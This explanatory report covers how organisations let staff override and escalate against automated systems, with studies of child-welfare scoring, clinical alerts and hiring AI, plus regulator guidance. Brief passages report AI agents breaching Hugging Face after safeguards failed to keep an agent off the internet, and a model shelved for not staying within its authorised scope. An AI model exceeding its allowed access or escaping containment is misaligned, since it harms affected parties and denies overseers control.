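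OpenAI changed its policy after the shooting. Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* reports that the company committed to notifying authorities about credible threats and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not having reported the first account. OpenAI also told the *Guardian* that it had strengthened how it assesses and escalates possible violence. But someone still has to decide which threats are credible, and the reviewers were allegedly overruled on that decision. The new commitment would help them more if managers had to record and sign their reasons for rejecting a referral.

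### What staff are promised when they raise a concern

Large AI developers have policies for employees who want to report a problem. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, published in 2024, includes an anonymous hotline and prohibits retaliation against people who report in good faith. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets rules for managing dangerous capabilities, Anthropic committed to letting staff report breaches of those rules anonymously and to protecting them from retaliation. It also promised a way to take a report to the board if it concerned the executive in charge of the policy.

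These policies are most useful to someone who has time to write a report and doubts that her manager will listen, but an on-call engineer responding to an alarm needs to know whether she may stop the run.

Raising a concern with senior executives may not change anything. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a *New York Times* article, describes emails that two OpenAI employees sent to senior executives months before the Hugging Face intrusion. They worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible for the models to come out on time, and the employees say no extra security measures followed.

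A spokesperson said that OpenAI takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for raising them. The *Times* is suing OpenAI over copyright, and the employees spoke anonymously, but the paper's reporters saw the messages. OpenAI's own investigation also supports the employees' main point. The two had asked for roughly what OpenAI later decided it needed, and the company says the monitoring it has since introduced would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI improved that monitoring with hindsight, so an earlier version might have done worse.

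Outsiders who reported weaknesses to OpenAI had similar trouble. In September, the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit that studies security, submitted a serious flaw through the company's official programme for such reports. The report made no progress until Patrick Wardle, one of the researchers, contacted friends at OpenAI and its head of security, who responded.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, legally protects some employees who raise concerns at companies that train the largest AI models. It applies to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of "critical safety incidents". They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or a colleague who is also covered and can investigate or correct the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its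 activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk". That means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal channel. They must give whoever made a report monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter. Taylor and Palmen, whose warnings went unanswered in Australia and the Netherlands, would have benefited from both duties. But an executive could comply by writing each month that the company had looked into the matter and planned no change.

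The law would protect some of the staff in this year's incidents better than others. The two employees who emailed OpenAI's executives wrote to people with authority over them, and monitoring models may well have been part of their jobs. Before July, they would have struggled to show a specific danger as large as the law requires. They would have had an easier claim if they reasonably believed that OpenAI was breaking its published safety framework, because the law requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

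SB 53 would probably not have protected an abuse reviewer who worried about a single gunman, even if the law had existed in 2025. One shooting by a user is unlikely to meet the definition of catastrophic risk, and the Canadian police are not among those she may report to. The act also protects only employees, not contractors. It offers little help to an on-call engineer who stops an evaluation on her own judgement, because it protects people for disclosing a danger and has no provision for halting a run. If her manager held the lost days of testing against her, she would have to argue that he was really punishing her for what she had reported.

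### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of security concerns raised by its researchers, according to DT Next. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests and that OpenAI had planned to release it in October.

OpenAI has not said publicly who those researchers were. They may have been evaluators reporting a failed test, or senior staff with direct access to Altman. It isn't known whether anyone argued for releasing the model anyway, who made the final decision, or whether a written threshold left the company little choice.

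The timing probably made the concerns easier to raise. A few days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its new safeguards had failed to keep an agent off the internet, and it had paused training of its most advanced models. By then, an executive who insisted on the October date would have been taking an obvious risk. When the two employees sent their emails months earlier, OpenAI had kept to its release schedule. The decision on Astra shows that test results can stop a release at OpenAI after a public scandal, but it is weak evidence that test results would have stopped a release before the scandal.

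It is also easier to stop a release than a test that is already running, because a model stays inside the company until someone decides to publish it, while a test continues until someone interrupts it. Reviewing releases more carefully would not have prevented the intrusion at Hugging Face, because the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

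## When does overriding an automated output improve the result?

Overriding an automated output improves the result only if staff can tell wrong outputs from right ones. If they override right outputs more often than wrong ones, giving them a faster way to override and a milder penalty for doing so will produce more mistakes. California's hospitals made a similar objection when they warned that AB 2575 could harm patients.

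### Counting the errors

Suppose a system gives 1,000 yes-or-no answers and 100 of them are wrong. One team overrides 60 of the wrong answers and 30 of the right ones. That leaves 40 of the original errors and adds 30 new ones, so the total falls from 100 to 70. A second team overrides 20 wrong answers and 60 right ones, which leaves 80 of the original errors and adds 60 new ones, so the total rises to 140.

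The two teams override about equally often, 90 times and 80 times, so a manager could not tell from the override rate alone which one was helping. With yes-or-no answers, overrides reduce the number of errors if more than half of the overridden answers were wrong. Two thirds of the answers the first team overrode were wrong, compared with a quarter for the second team, so only the first team reduced errors. Many real outputs, such as a drug dose or a benefit payment, are harder to correct because a person can replace one wrong figure with another.

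Overriding also becomes riskier as the system improves. The first team catches 60% of wrong answers and mistakenly overrides 3.3% of right ones. If the team keeps these rates when checking a better system that makes only 10 errors in 1,000 answers, it will correct 6 errors and overturn 33 right answers, so the total number of errors will rise from 10 to 37. The team would probably become more cautious if it were told how rarely the new system is wrong.

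The two kinds of error may not be equally harmful. The second team's overrides remove 20 errors and add 60, which is still worthwhile if leaving a wrong output in place does more than three times as much harm as overturning a right one. That could be true of a decision to cut off someone's rent money. With sepsis alerts, dismissing a correct alert usually does more harm than acting on a false one.

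Removing every penalty for mistaken refusals could therefore lead clerks to override too readily. In the earlier model of the clerk's choice, a clerk who faced no sanction refused once she was 30% sure the output was wrong. If both errors do equal harm, she should override only when she is at least 50% sure. At 40%, she would do better to hold the letter and escalate it, so an office can be more lenient about escalations than about overrides.

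### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to see whether experienced staff notice wrong outputs in real work. When someone phones the county's hotline to report that a child may be in danger, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given most reports a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records about the family. If the tool predicts a high enough risk that the child will enter foster care, it adds a "mandatory" flag, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

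A fault made the tool read some records as zero, so some scores workers saw were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with workers' decisions, using 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction. Workers investigated 66% of all cases with a mandatory flag, but only 57% of those flagged by mistake.

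The call workers were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases that showed a score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. Investigators opened a child-welfare case for more than half of the underestimated families they visited, compared with 15% of the others. The call workers had evidently identified families who needed help, not just guessed what the software would have calculated without the fault.

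De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two likely reasons. The workers heard the call and could open the original records, which still contained the correct information. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. New employees who have always worked with a score might not do as well.

The workers did less well with scores that were too high. Except at the top of the scale, they investigated families whose scores were too high about as often as families with correct scores. Many of the errors were also small, and the study measures them against the tool's own recalculated score, which is only a prediction. The results show that trained staff with good information can catch some serious errors, even when an override needs a supervisor's approval. They don't show whether the workers' overrides did more good than harm overall.

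### Racial disparities in the same county

A second study of the Allegheny tool, by Cheng and colleagues (2022), compared its effect on Black and white families with that of the workers who used it. The county then supplied better data, and the researchers repeated the analysis in Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. These are the revised figures:

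| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The hypothetical rule is to investigate every child whom the tool rates as high risk. This would have led to more investigations overall, which can by itself widen a gap measured in percentage points. But the ratio would also have been higher, with Black children investigated 1.36 times as often as white children under the rule, compared with 1.16 times when workers used the tool. The workers thus prevented the tool from making the disparity worse, though their decisions were about as unequal with the tool as without it.

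The study is much less informative about accuracy. In the original analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%. In the revised analysis, the workers were right for 50.4% and the tool for 48.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. They also question the measure, because it depends on later events that the decision itself can influence. For example, an investigation may lead to a child's removal from home, which then counts as evidence that the child was at risk.

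A smaller racial gap doesn't prove that the overrides were right. They improved the result if workers spared Black families needless investigations, but not if workers overlooked children in danger. To judge the overrides, researchers need a measure of harm that doesn't come from the child-welfare agency.

### A randomised trial with hospital records

Grimon and Mills (2025, revised February 2026) found such a measure in hospital records. Their paper, *Better Together?*, describes a randomised trial of a similar tool in another American county, with 4,681 children. Teams of about five social workers met each morning to decide which reports to investigate. For a randomly chosen set of families, they could also consult a risk score, which they were free to ignore.

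Children in the group with the tool had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams did not investigate more families than before, or more of the children with high scores. The teams improved their choices by using information other than the scores. Notes from their meetings suggest that the tool summarised each family's history, which left them more time to think about what had changed and who had custody.

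The trial also gives some evidence against forcing staff to follow a score. Teams did not investigate some children with the highest score, 20. When teams did not have the tool, these children later suffered almost 0.6 standard deviations more harm than average, on an index based on hospital visits. When teams had the tool, the difference was only 0.1. Teams with the tool were apparently finding most of the endangered children using their own judgment, so requiring them to investigate every child with a 20 would have added many investigations and prevented little harm.

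This trial is better evidence than the Allegheny studies, but it did not directly test overriding. It compared teams that had the tool with teams that didn't, and no team had to follow it. Grimon and Mills had to simulate what the algorithm would have done alone. Even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, the teams did slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The improvement among children who scored 20 also just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

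### Recruiters and bank staff

The European Commission's experiment on hiring and lending, mentioned earlier, had a much less encouraging result. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) describe it in full in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*. They first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to play the applicants, who added up numbers for five minutes as a work test and decided how much of a loan to repay.

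The researchers then trained two kinds of AI model to predict how well an applicant would do. The "generic" model used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. The "fair" model left out gender and nationality. Finally, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each made 12 choices between two applicants, and earned more if they chose well. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had recommendations from the fair AI and 477 had recommendations from the generic one.

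The professionals mostly ignored both AIs. Even when an AI's output clearly favoured one option, they chose that option only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one, although the researchers had warned the group using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following either AI, and by that measure they resembled the second team in the arithmetic.

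The recommendations still had some influence. Professionals who decided without AI tended to prefer women and Germans. The fair AI removed the preference for women but not the one for Germans. The generic AI, which favoured men and Germans, shifted choices away from women and Italians. So the overseers rejected much useful advice while taking on some of the AI's bias. Participants' own preferences about gender and nationality had about the same effect in all three groups.

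*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, bases its finding that professionals put their company's interests first on interviews and workshops with only 13 volunteers after the experiment. The volunteers saw their role as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. This is enough to show that some professionals think this way, but not how many. The experiment itself did not set a company's interests against fairness.

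Much of the difference between this experiment's results and those of the child-welfare studies probably arises because the professionals and the AI had almost the same information. The researchers deliberately gave the AI no information that the professionals lacked, and the professionals could not phone the applicant or open a file to learn more. In Allegheny County, by contrast, the workers had heard the call. The experiment therefore tests overriding where people have the least to contribute. The stakes were also low, since participants earned about €4 to €6 and nobody got or lost a real job.

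### Why some people override better than others

Judges usually have information that an algorithm lacks, because they can read the case file and hear both sides, but many still override its recommendations badly. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviews evidence from several American jurisdictions that judges often reject recommendations to release defendants before trial and tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

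But an average can hide large differences between judges. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a study of 62 judges in which some did better than the algorithm. When the researchers gave a model more of the information the judges had, it predicted the successful judges' decisions better and the unsuccessful judges' decisions worse. The successful judges may have been using relevant facts while the others responded to something else, but this explanation is tentative because the sample was small.

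If some judges improve on the algorithm, a court that abolished overrides because they did harm on average would also lose the good ones. It would do better to find out which judges these are and in which kinds of case their overrides help.

### When overriding becomes routine

Doctors can dismiss most medication alerts in a few seconds, and very often do. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) covers a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, whose software warned doctors about possible drug interactions. In 2020 the software produced 7,098 alerts for inpatients, and doctors overrode 92.2% of them.

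The doctors may have heeded many of the warnings they overrode. In 33% of the overrides, they recorded that they would monitor the patient as recommended, and in another 27.1% that they would adjust the dose as recommended. A doctor who prescribes both drugs and orders an extra blood test has accepted the warning, although the software counts an override. But some doctors may have given whichever reason closed the alert fastest.

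The same override rate can be harmless or very dangerous. Suppose 50 of 1,000 alerts warn of a serious danger and doctors override 920 of the 1,000. If they read every alert, they can accept all 50 important ones. If they override from habit, they will dismiss about 46 of the 50.

*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that repeated false alarms can lead clinicians to override alerts out of habit and miss the ones that matter. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites research in which clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept an alert with each additional one they received during a visit. The programmers who approved nearly every command from an AI agent had a similar problem, except that their habit was to approve.

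Clinicians are more selective about overriding some alerts. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings that a patient's genes may slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Between 2020 and 2024, clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 such alerts, or 37%. They overrode 60% when the patient had taken one of these drugs before and, by subtraction, about 4% when the patient had not. They also overrode fewer alerts for patients with the higher-risk genetic result. This looks more like judgement than habit, although longer use may still harm a patient who has tolerated a painkiller before.

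Someone has to look at the patient's case to know whether an override was appropriate. Bauer, Busse and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, separately assessed whether alerts at Erlangen University Hospital in Germany had appropriate content and whether they were relevant to the patient. An alert can be correct about an interaction between two drugs and still be useless to a doctor who is already monitoring the patient for it, in which case the doctor is right to dismiss it. A study that checked only whether alerts were accurate would misclassify that override as an error.

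### Can override rights excuse a bad system?

Green mainly objects that the right to override can make a bad system look acceptable. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Most of the research he reviewed suggested that people could not do what these policies expected of them. Officials can still point to the person who makes the final decision, and the public worries less about the algorithm. Green argues that if an agency doesn't trust an algorithm without many overrides, it should improve the algorithm or stop using it.

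In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial risk score called COMPAS at sentencing. The court was worried about errors and bias in the scores, but relied on judges to use their discretion. In Detroit, police arrested an innocent Black man after a facial recognition system matched him to the wrong picture. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers, although the chief had said that the technology was wrong 96% of the time. Elish would call those officers a moral crumple zone, meaning people who are blamed for the failures of a system they had little control over, since their superiors had chosen it.

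Green also criticises guidance that treats a decision as fully automated if staff agree with the algorithm too often. An agency might respond by encouraging staff to disagree more. If a system makes 10 errors in 1,000 outputs and the agency wants 50 overrides, even a reviewer who catches every error has to overturn 40 correct outputs, which raises the number of errors from 10 to 40.

Overrides can supply the evidence an agency needs to fix or withdraw a system, since testing before adoption won't catch every fault. In Allegheny County, a fault affected the data that the tool read once it was in use, and workers disagreed with many of the resulting scores. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes similar problems in a hospital. One alert, meant for staff admitting patients, also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the record.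 Another, about suicide risk, relied on the patient's general list of diagnoses instead of the reason for admission. A nurse who dismisses such an alert every day has information that could help the people who maintain the software correct it.

Overrides can reveal a fault in the system only if somebody examines them. Allegheny's workers corrected individual cases without discovering the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers might have noticed it if the screen had shown the information behind each score, but warn that the workers might then have trusted that information and stopped checking the original records. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that organisations review overrides for bias and use the results to improve the AI. Without such a review, Green's criticism still applies, because staff keep correcting the same mistake and the agency can claim that its safeguard works.

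Green does not want to hand decisions over to algorithms. He proposes that an agency publish evidence that an algorithm suits the decision and that people can oversee it effectively, and get public approval before using it. The trial by Grimon and Mills, which appeared after his article, is the kind of evidence he asks for. It weakens the case for his general pessimism about overseers, at least for well-informed teams using a tool that adds to what they already know.

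His argument is strongest against systems that are usually wrong. If 600 of 1,000 debt letters are mistaken and staff catch 60% of the errors, 240 people still receive a false demand. The office should stop using that system, however good its staff are at overriding it.

### What makes an override likely to help

Staff are most likely to improve on a system when they know they have relevant information that it lacks. Adam Hart saw a dialysis catheter that the sepsis protocol did not account for. In the trial by Grimon and Mills, the agency kept the current allegation out of the algorithm, so every social worker knew that the score reflected only the family's past. An agency that adds every available fact to its algorithm may improve its predictions but leave staff unsure what they can contribute.

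People do not reliably judge on their own when overriding an automated output will improve the result. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, cites research in which people relied too much on an algorithm when their own knowledge was valuable and too little when it wasn't. A benefits office could help by telling clerks which records its matching program uses. A clerk who knows that the program can't detect when an employer has changed its name has good reason to override a flag caused by such a change, and much more reason than if she only felt that the claimant sounded honest.

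Staff also need enough time to use what they know. In the child-protection trial, nearly all the reduction in harm came from complicated cases, such as those that teams discussed for at least 15 minutes or described as uncertain. Staff with five minutes per case may do better to follow a good system unless they notice an obvious error.

Prompt feedback should help staff learn when their disagreement is justified. Retail has this advantage, because a merchant can see within weeks whether the parts he ordered have sold. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) note that many firms let managers override automated tools because managers may know something the data doesn't include. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, their paper, tests that discretion at a car-parts retailer. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues used two field experiments to measure the effect of managers'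 overrides at the online retailer Zalando, where algorithms price most products.

Experiments are useful even when sales figures arrive quickly. A merchant who overrides the tool and orders extra batteries before a cold winter may sell them all, but if he had to discount the last hundred, the tool's smaller order might have made more money. To judge whether he was right to override it, he needs to compare his results with those for similar products that the tool managed alone.

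In public services, staff often get feedback on only one of the two choices they can make. A hotline worker who sends an investigator can learn what the investigator found, but if she decides against a visit, she may hear nothing more unless someone reports the family again. A judge will find out if a defendant he releases misses his court date, but never learns whether one he detains would have come. Staff can therefore repeat the same mistake for years while gaining confidence in their judgement. The professionals in the European Commission's study complained that they had no feedback on their own decisions or the AI's, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

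## How can an organisation build a route and test that it works?

An organisation can build a route by writing down what happens at each step after an employee objects to an automated output, including who has to answer her and whether the output is on hold until then. It then has to test the route with known errors, because if staff correct very little, the records alone won't show whether the system is accurate or the staff have given up objecting.

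The benefits office from the opening example can serve as a model. Suppose its matching program flags 200 claims a week as possible fraud, or about 10,000 a year, and 5% of the flags are wrong. Each flag generates a proposal to cut the claimant's benefit and send a debt letter, and one of ten clerks checks the proposal. These figures are illustrative, and an office with different deadlines would need different rules.

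### A complete route for one office

| Element | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Who may object | Any clerk who handles the flag or talks to the claimant, including agency staff | The person who learns that a flag is wrong may not be the one assigned to the case. |
| Grounds | A specific reason to doubt the flag, or too little time or information to check it | A clerk who had to prove the error first could never object to a flag based on records she can't see. |
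| Control on the screen | Buttons for "send", "clear the flag" and "hold and ask", all the same size and none preselected | A clerk in a hurry tends to use the button that is easiest to find. |
| Effort | One reason from a short list for every choice, with optional comments | If only objections need a reason, staff save time by agreeing. |
| Hold rule | The letter and the deduction wait for a decision, while the normal benefit continues | A short delay to a correct debt costs the office little, but a wrong deduction can cost a claimant the rent. |
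| Recipient | A reviewer named on a daily rota and a named deputy, neither of whom has a savings target | People who share an inbox can each assume that somebody else is reading it. |
| Reply deadline | A decision with reasons by the end of the next working day | A longer wait would delay correct debts and discourage clerks from objecting. |
| Second recipient | The head of internal audit, who receives any objection that is unanswered at the deadline or that the clerk still disputes | Managers responsible for the savings have a motive to reject objections. |
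| Good-faith mistakes | They don't count in appraisals, and time spent on objections comes off the daily target | A clerk who expects to suffer for a mistake will object only when she is nearly certain. |
| Suspension | Three upheld objections with the same cause in five working days suspend flags of that kind, and 15 upheld objections in a week suspend the program | A fault usually affects more people than the clerks happen to notice. |

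A clerk should clear a flag when she has evidence that settles the case, such as a record of the employer's change of name. If she only has a doubt, she should hold the letter and ask. A mistaken hold delays the letter by about a day, but clearing a flag by mistake may lose the office a genuine debt.

Asking for a reason every time adds little work if the list is short. At ten seconds a flag, the ten clerks would together spend about 33 minutes a week on it. The list should include "ran out of time" as a reason, so that the office learns where the workload prevents proper checks.

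A mistake is in good faith if the clerk honestly believed the reason she gave. Clearing a flag as a favour to a friend doesn't count. A clerk who keeps making honest mistakes needs training, and if that doesn't help, the office may have to give her other work. The head of audit should approve the move, because otherwise a manager could use it to get rid of a clerk who often objects.

### When objections suspend the program

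The limit of 15 has to be high enough that an ordinary bad week doesn't trigger a suspension. Suppose clerks normally catch six of the ten wrong flags each week and the reviewer upholds all six objections. If the errors are independent, the count of upheld objections will reach 15 by chance in about one week in 700, or once in 14 years. A fault that tripled the wrong flags would raise the average to 18 and create a 79% chance of a suspension in the first week.

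But if clerks catch only one wrong flag in five, the same fault raises the count from two a week to six, and the program will almost certainly keep running. The limit on objections with the same cause is more sensitive. If the 20 extra wrong flags all came from the renamed firm, these clerks would still object to about four of them, which is enough to suspend flags of that kind.

In the opening example, the clerk would clear the man's flag on Monday and choose "employer counted twice" as her reason. By Tuesday, two colleagues would have done the same for his workmates. Once the reviewer had upheld all three objections, the software would hold the letters to everyone else at the firm while the maintenance unit corrected the names. Other debt letters would go out as usual.

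An objection still unanswered at the deadline should count as upheld until somebody decides it. Otherwise a slow reviewer could keep a faulty program running by doing nothing. The head of audit, not the manager who wants the savings, should sign the decision to restart. Real fraud continues while the program is suspended, but the office can store the flags and work through them afterwards.

### What the EDPS recommends

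The EDPS's 2025 report on human oversight recommended that organisations give staff enough time to review outputs, train them on cases in which the system failed, and make sure they can override it without fearing consequences. After a failure, the organisation should look for the root cause instead of blaming the operator. For example, if a controller misses an alert because the system produced more than anyone could manage, the organisation should find out why it produced so many.

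In May 2026 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) turned its recommendations into a self-assessment for EU institutions, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). An institution can use it to check whether its override buttons are easy to reach, whether job descriptions mention the power to override, and whether each operator has a maximum workload per shift. The law firm DLA Piper considers the checklist useful well beyond EU institutions.

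The checklist goes further than the office's rules on stopping a system. Under it, operators should be able to "pause or halt the entire system" when they suspect a systemic fault, without risk of reprisal. A benefits office could reasonably let any clerk stop the system until the reviewer answers, since flags can wait. The office would still need the automatic limit, because a single clerk may not dare to stop everyone's work, and no clerk sees all the objections.

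The checklist also recommends that at least two people independently oversee decisions with legal effects, such as withdrawing someone's money. If each of two clerks catches 60% of the wrong flags and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 84%, because both miss only 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. The gain will be smaller if both look at the same misleading screen, or if the second clerk knows what the first decided. At 20 minutes a flag, the second check would take another 67 hours a week, so the office might reserve the second check for the largest deductions.

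When the two disagree, the checklist calls for a documented escalation process with a tie-breaker and, where necessary, a referral to senior management. But it sets no deadline for the answer and no rule on whether the output is put on hold in the meantime. An institution could meet the escalation requirement with a process that takes three weeks, and the senior managers who break the tie may be responsible for the savings target. These gaps are understandable because the EDPS presents the checklist as an aid to reflection, not a formal test of compliance, but an office that copied it would still have to fill them.

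It also warns that a system which needs frequent human intervention to work properly should not be in use until its developers have fixed it. It doesn't define "frequent", so a manager under pressure can argue that this week's overrides don't qualify. That is a good reason to set a threshold before the program starts, even if it is partly a guess.

### What the UK regulator recommends

Under UK data protection law, an organisation owes people extra safeguards when it makes a significant decision about them, such as one about their benefits, without "meaningful human involvement". The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft published in March, says that for a reviewer's involvement to count, she should assess the decision, take account of the relevant data, and have the training and authority to change the outcome.

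A staff member should review every decision before it takes effect, as occasional spot checks aren't enough. A benefits office that lets clerks override flags but gives them no time to read the files may therefore legally be making automated decisions. It would then have to explain each decision to the claimant, hear his side, and let him contest it and have a person review it.

The timing requirement works as a partial hold rule, because the letter can't go out until somebody has considered it. But the draft doesn't cover a clerk who has considered the letter, disagreed with it and is waiting for an answer from someone senior. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) sets a deadline for answering claimants who challenge a decision, normally one month and up to three in complex cases, but no deadline for answering staff.

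The ICO's older guidance, *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?*, says more about employees. It says reviewers need the authority to override and the confidence that nobody will penalise them for doing so. That takes a supportive culture as well as a policy. It also says organisations should have a clear escalation policy and, if necessary, suspend a system when they find serious or frequent mistakes. This is close to the office's route, but each organisation must decide who receives an escalation and how many mistakes are too many.

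| Question | EU checklist | UK guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Are staff safe from penalties? | Yes, when they halt the system | Yes, when they override an output |
| Who receives an escalation? | A tie-breaker, then senior management if necessary | The organisation decides |
| Does the output wait? | No rule | A person must review it before it takes effect, but there is no rule for a pending escalation |
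| How soon must staff get an answer? | No deadline | No deadline |
| When must the system stop? | When operators use their power to halt it | After grave or frequent mistakes, if necessary |

Employers often believe they already meet the British standard. When the regulator looked at automated recruitment, most employers said that hiring managers reviewed the software's scores, but the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that managers were unlikely in practice to look at the low-scoring candidates. In one case study, a manager read the applications marked green and rejected the red ones after a glance. Clerks could easily do something similar by reading the files behind large debts and approving the small ones without checking, so an office should test each kind of flag separately.

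The British rules are still changing. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that the consultation on the draft closed on 29 May 2026 and that a statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is unlikely to take effect before 2027. The final guidance was due in the summer, but on 13 November the regulator's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its "AI and ADM guidance products" as forthcoming. The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

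### How much of the route rests on evidence

Equal effort is the best-supported element of the office's route because the annotation experiment described earlier tested it with random assignment. The EDPS also cites research in which people who experienced system failures during training showed less automation bias.

The hold rule rests on arithmetic and a judgement about which mistake does more harm. Knight Capital, Robodebt and Horizon support having a named recipient and a second one outside the line of management, but investigators chose those cases because something had gone badly wrong. The argument for protecting staff who make mistakes in good faith relies mostly on what workers at naviHealth and in Poland's job centres said about their fears. Their testimony is credible, but nobody compared them with similar colleagues who had protection.

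The one-day deadline and the limits of three and 15 are my judgement. Much of the EDPS checklist also appears to rest on expert judgement. Its 2025 report argued that empirical evidence must drive the design of oversight, but the checklist cites no studies for individual items such as "cool-down" periods after demanding decisions.

None of this research tested all the elements together, and they may interfere with one another. If holding a letter is easy and safe, clerks may hold every letter with a flag they have no time to check. One reviewer and a deputy would soon have a queue like the one in the earlier staffing calculation, and most objections would pass to the head of audit unread. An office can find out whether this happens only by testing its own route.

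### Why an override rate is not enough

Managers often start with the override rate because the software can count it at no extra cost. The office's program makes 10,000 proposals a year, and 5% of them, or 500, are wrong. If clerks override 1% of the proposals, or 100, they miss 400 of the errors even if every override is right.

A higher override rate doesn't prove that the clerks are doing better. If they overrode 5% of proposals at random, they would correct about 25 wrong ones and overturn 475 right ones, so total errors would rise from 500 to 950. Their override rate would still match the program's error rate, and a manager might well take that as a sign that they were catching its errors.

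Agreement rates have the same problem. The EDPS describes an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases, which could be excellent or terrible depending on how often the recommendations were right. The older ICO guidance sensibly treats routine agreement as a sign of automated decision-making only if reviewers also can't show that they genuinely assessed the outputs.

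To interpret an override rate, the office has to know how many flags are wrong. To find out, someone must recheck a random sample of decisions without knowing what the first clerk decided. The EDPS checklist gives 10% as an example sampling rate. A 10% sample of the year's decisions would include about 50 wrong flags, and the checker could count how many of those the clerks had corrected.

The sample has to include letters that clerks sent as well as flags they cleared. If the office rechecked only the cleared flags, clerks would have another reason not to override the program. Sampling happens after the fact, as the EDPS points out, so some claimants will already have received a false demand. A checker who relies on the same incomplete tax records as the program will miss the same errors.

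### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a known wrong output that a tester places in the workflow to find out whether staff catch it and can act on it. Airports use a similar method called Threat Image Projection, which the EDPS recommends as a model. The software adds an image of a fictional weapon to X-ray scans at unpredictable times, then immediately shows the screener whether she found or missed it. She learns from the test, and the possibility of another helps keep her alert when real weapons are rare.

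The benefits office could take closed cases in which the program was wrong, change the personal details and put the cases in the clerks' queues. The software must block any letter or deduction for these cases and leave them out of the count that suspends the program. The EDPS checklist recommends regular tests of this kind, if they do not harm anyone or make the operators' work worse.

Suppose the office plants 40 errors in a quarter, four for each clerk, and the clerks catch 24. That is 60%, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. This is accurate enough to tell a working route from a useless one, but not to detect a small improvement by the next quarter. The tester should ask clerks who sent a planted letter whether they had doubts. Those who noticed nothing may need better information on the screen, while those who noticed and sent it anyway may need a safer or quicker way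 to object.

The result depends heavily on which errors the tester plants. Managers who want a good score can choose obvious ones, and testers can't plant faults they haven't thought of. Someone outside the unit should therefore choose the errors, preferably from mistakes that claimants or tribunals discovered. Clerks can also learn to recognise the test cases and warn one another. They can improve their score by objecting to nearly everything, so the office has to count objections to correct flags too.

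The organisation should tell staff that it uses planted cases, but not when. At 20 minutes each, 40 planted cases a quarter take up about 13 hours that staff could otherwise spend on real claimants, which seems reasonable.

### Unannounced drills

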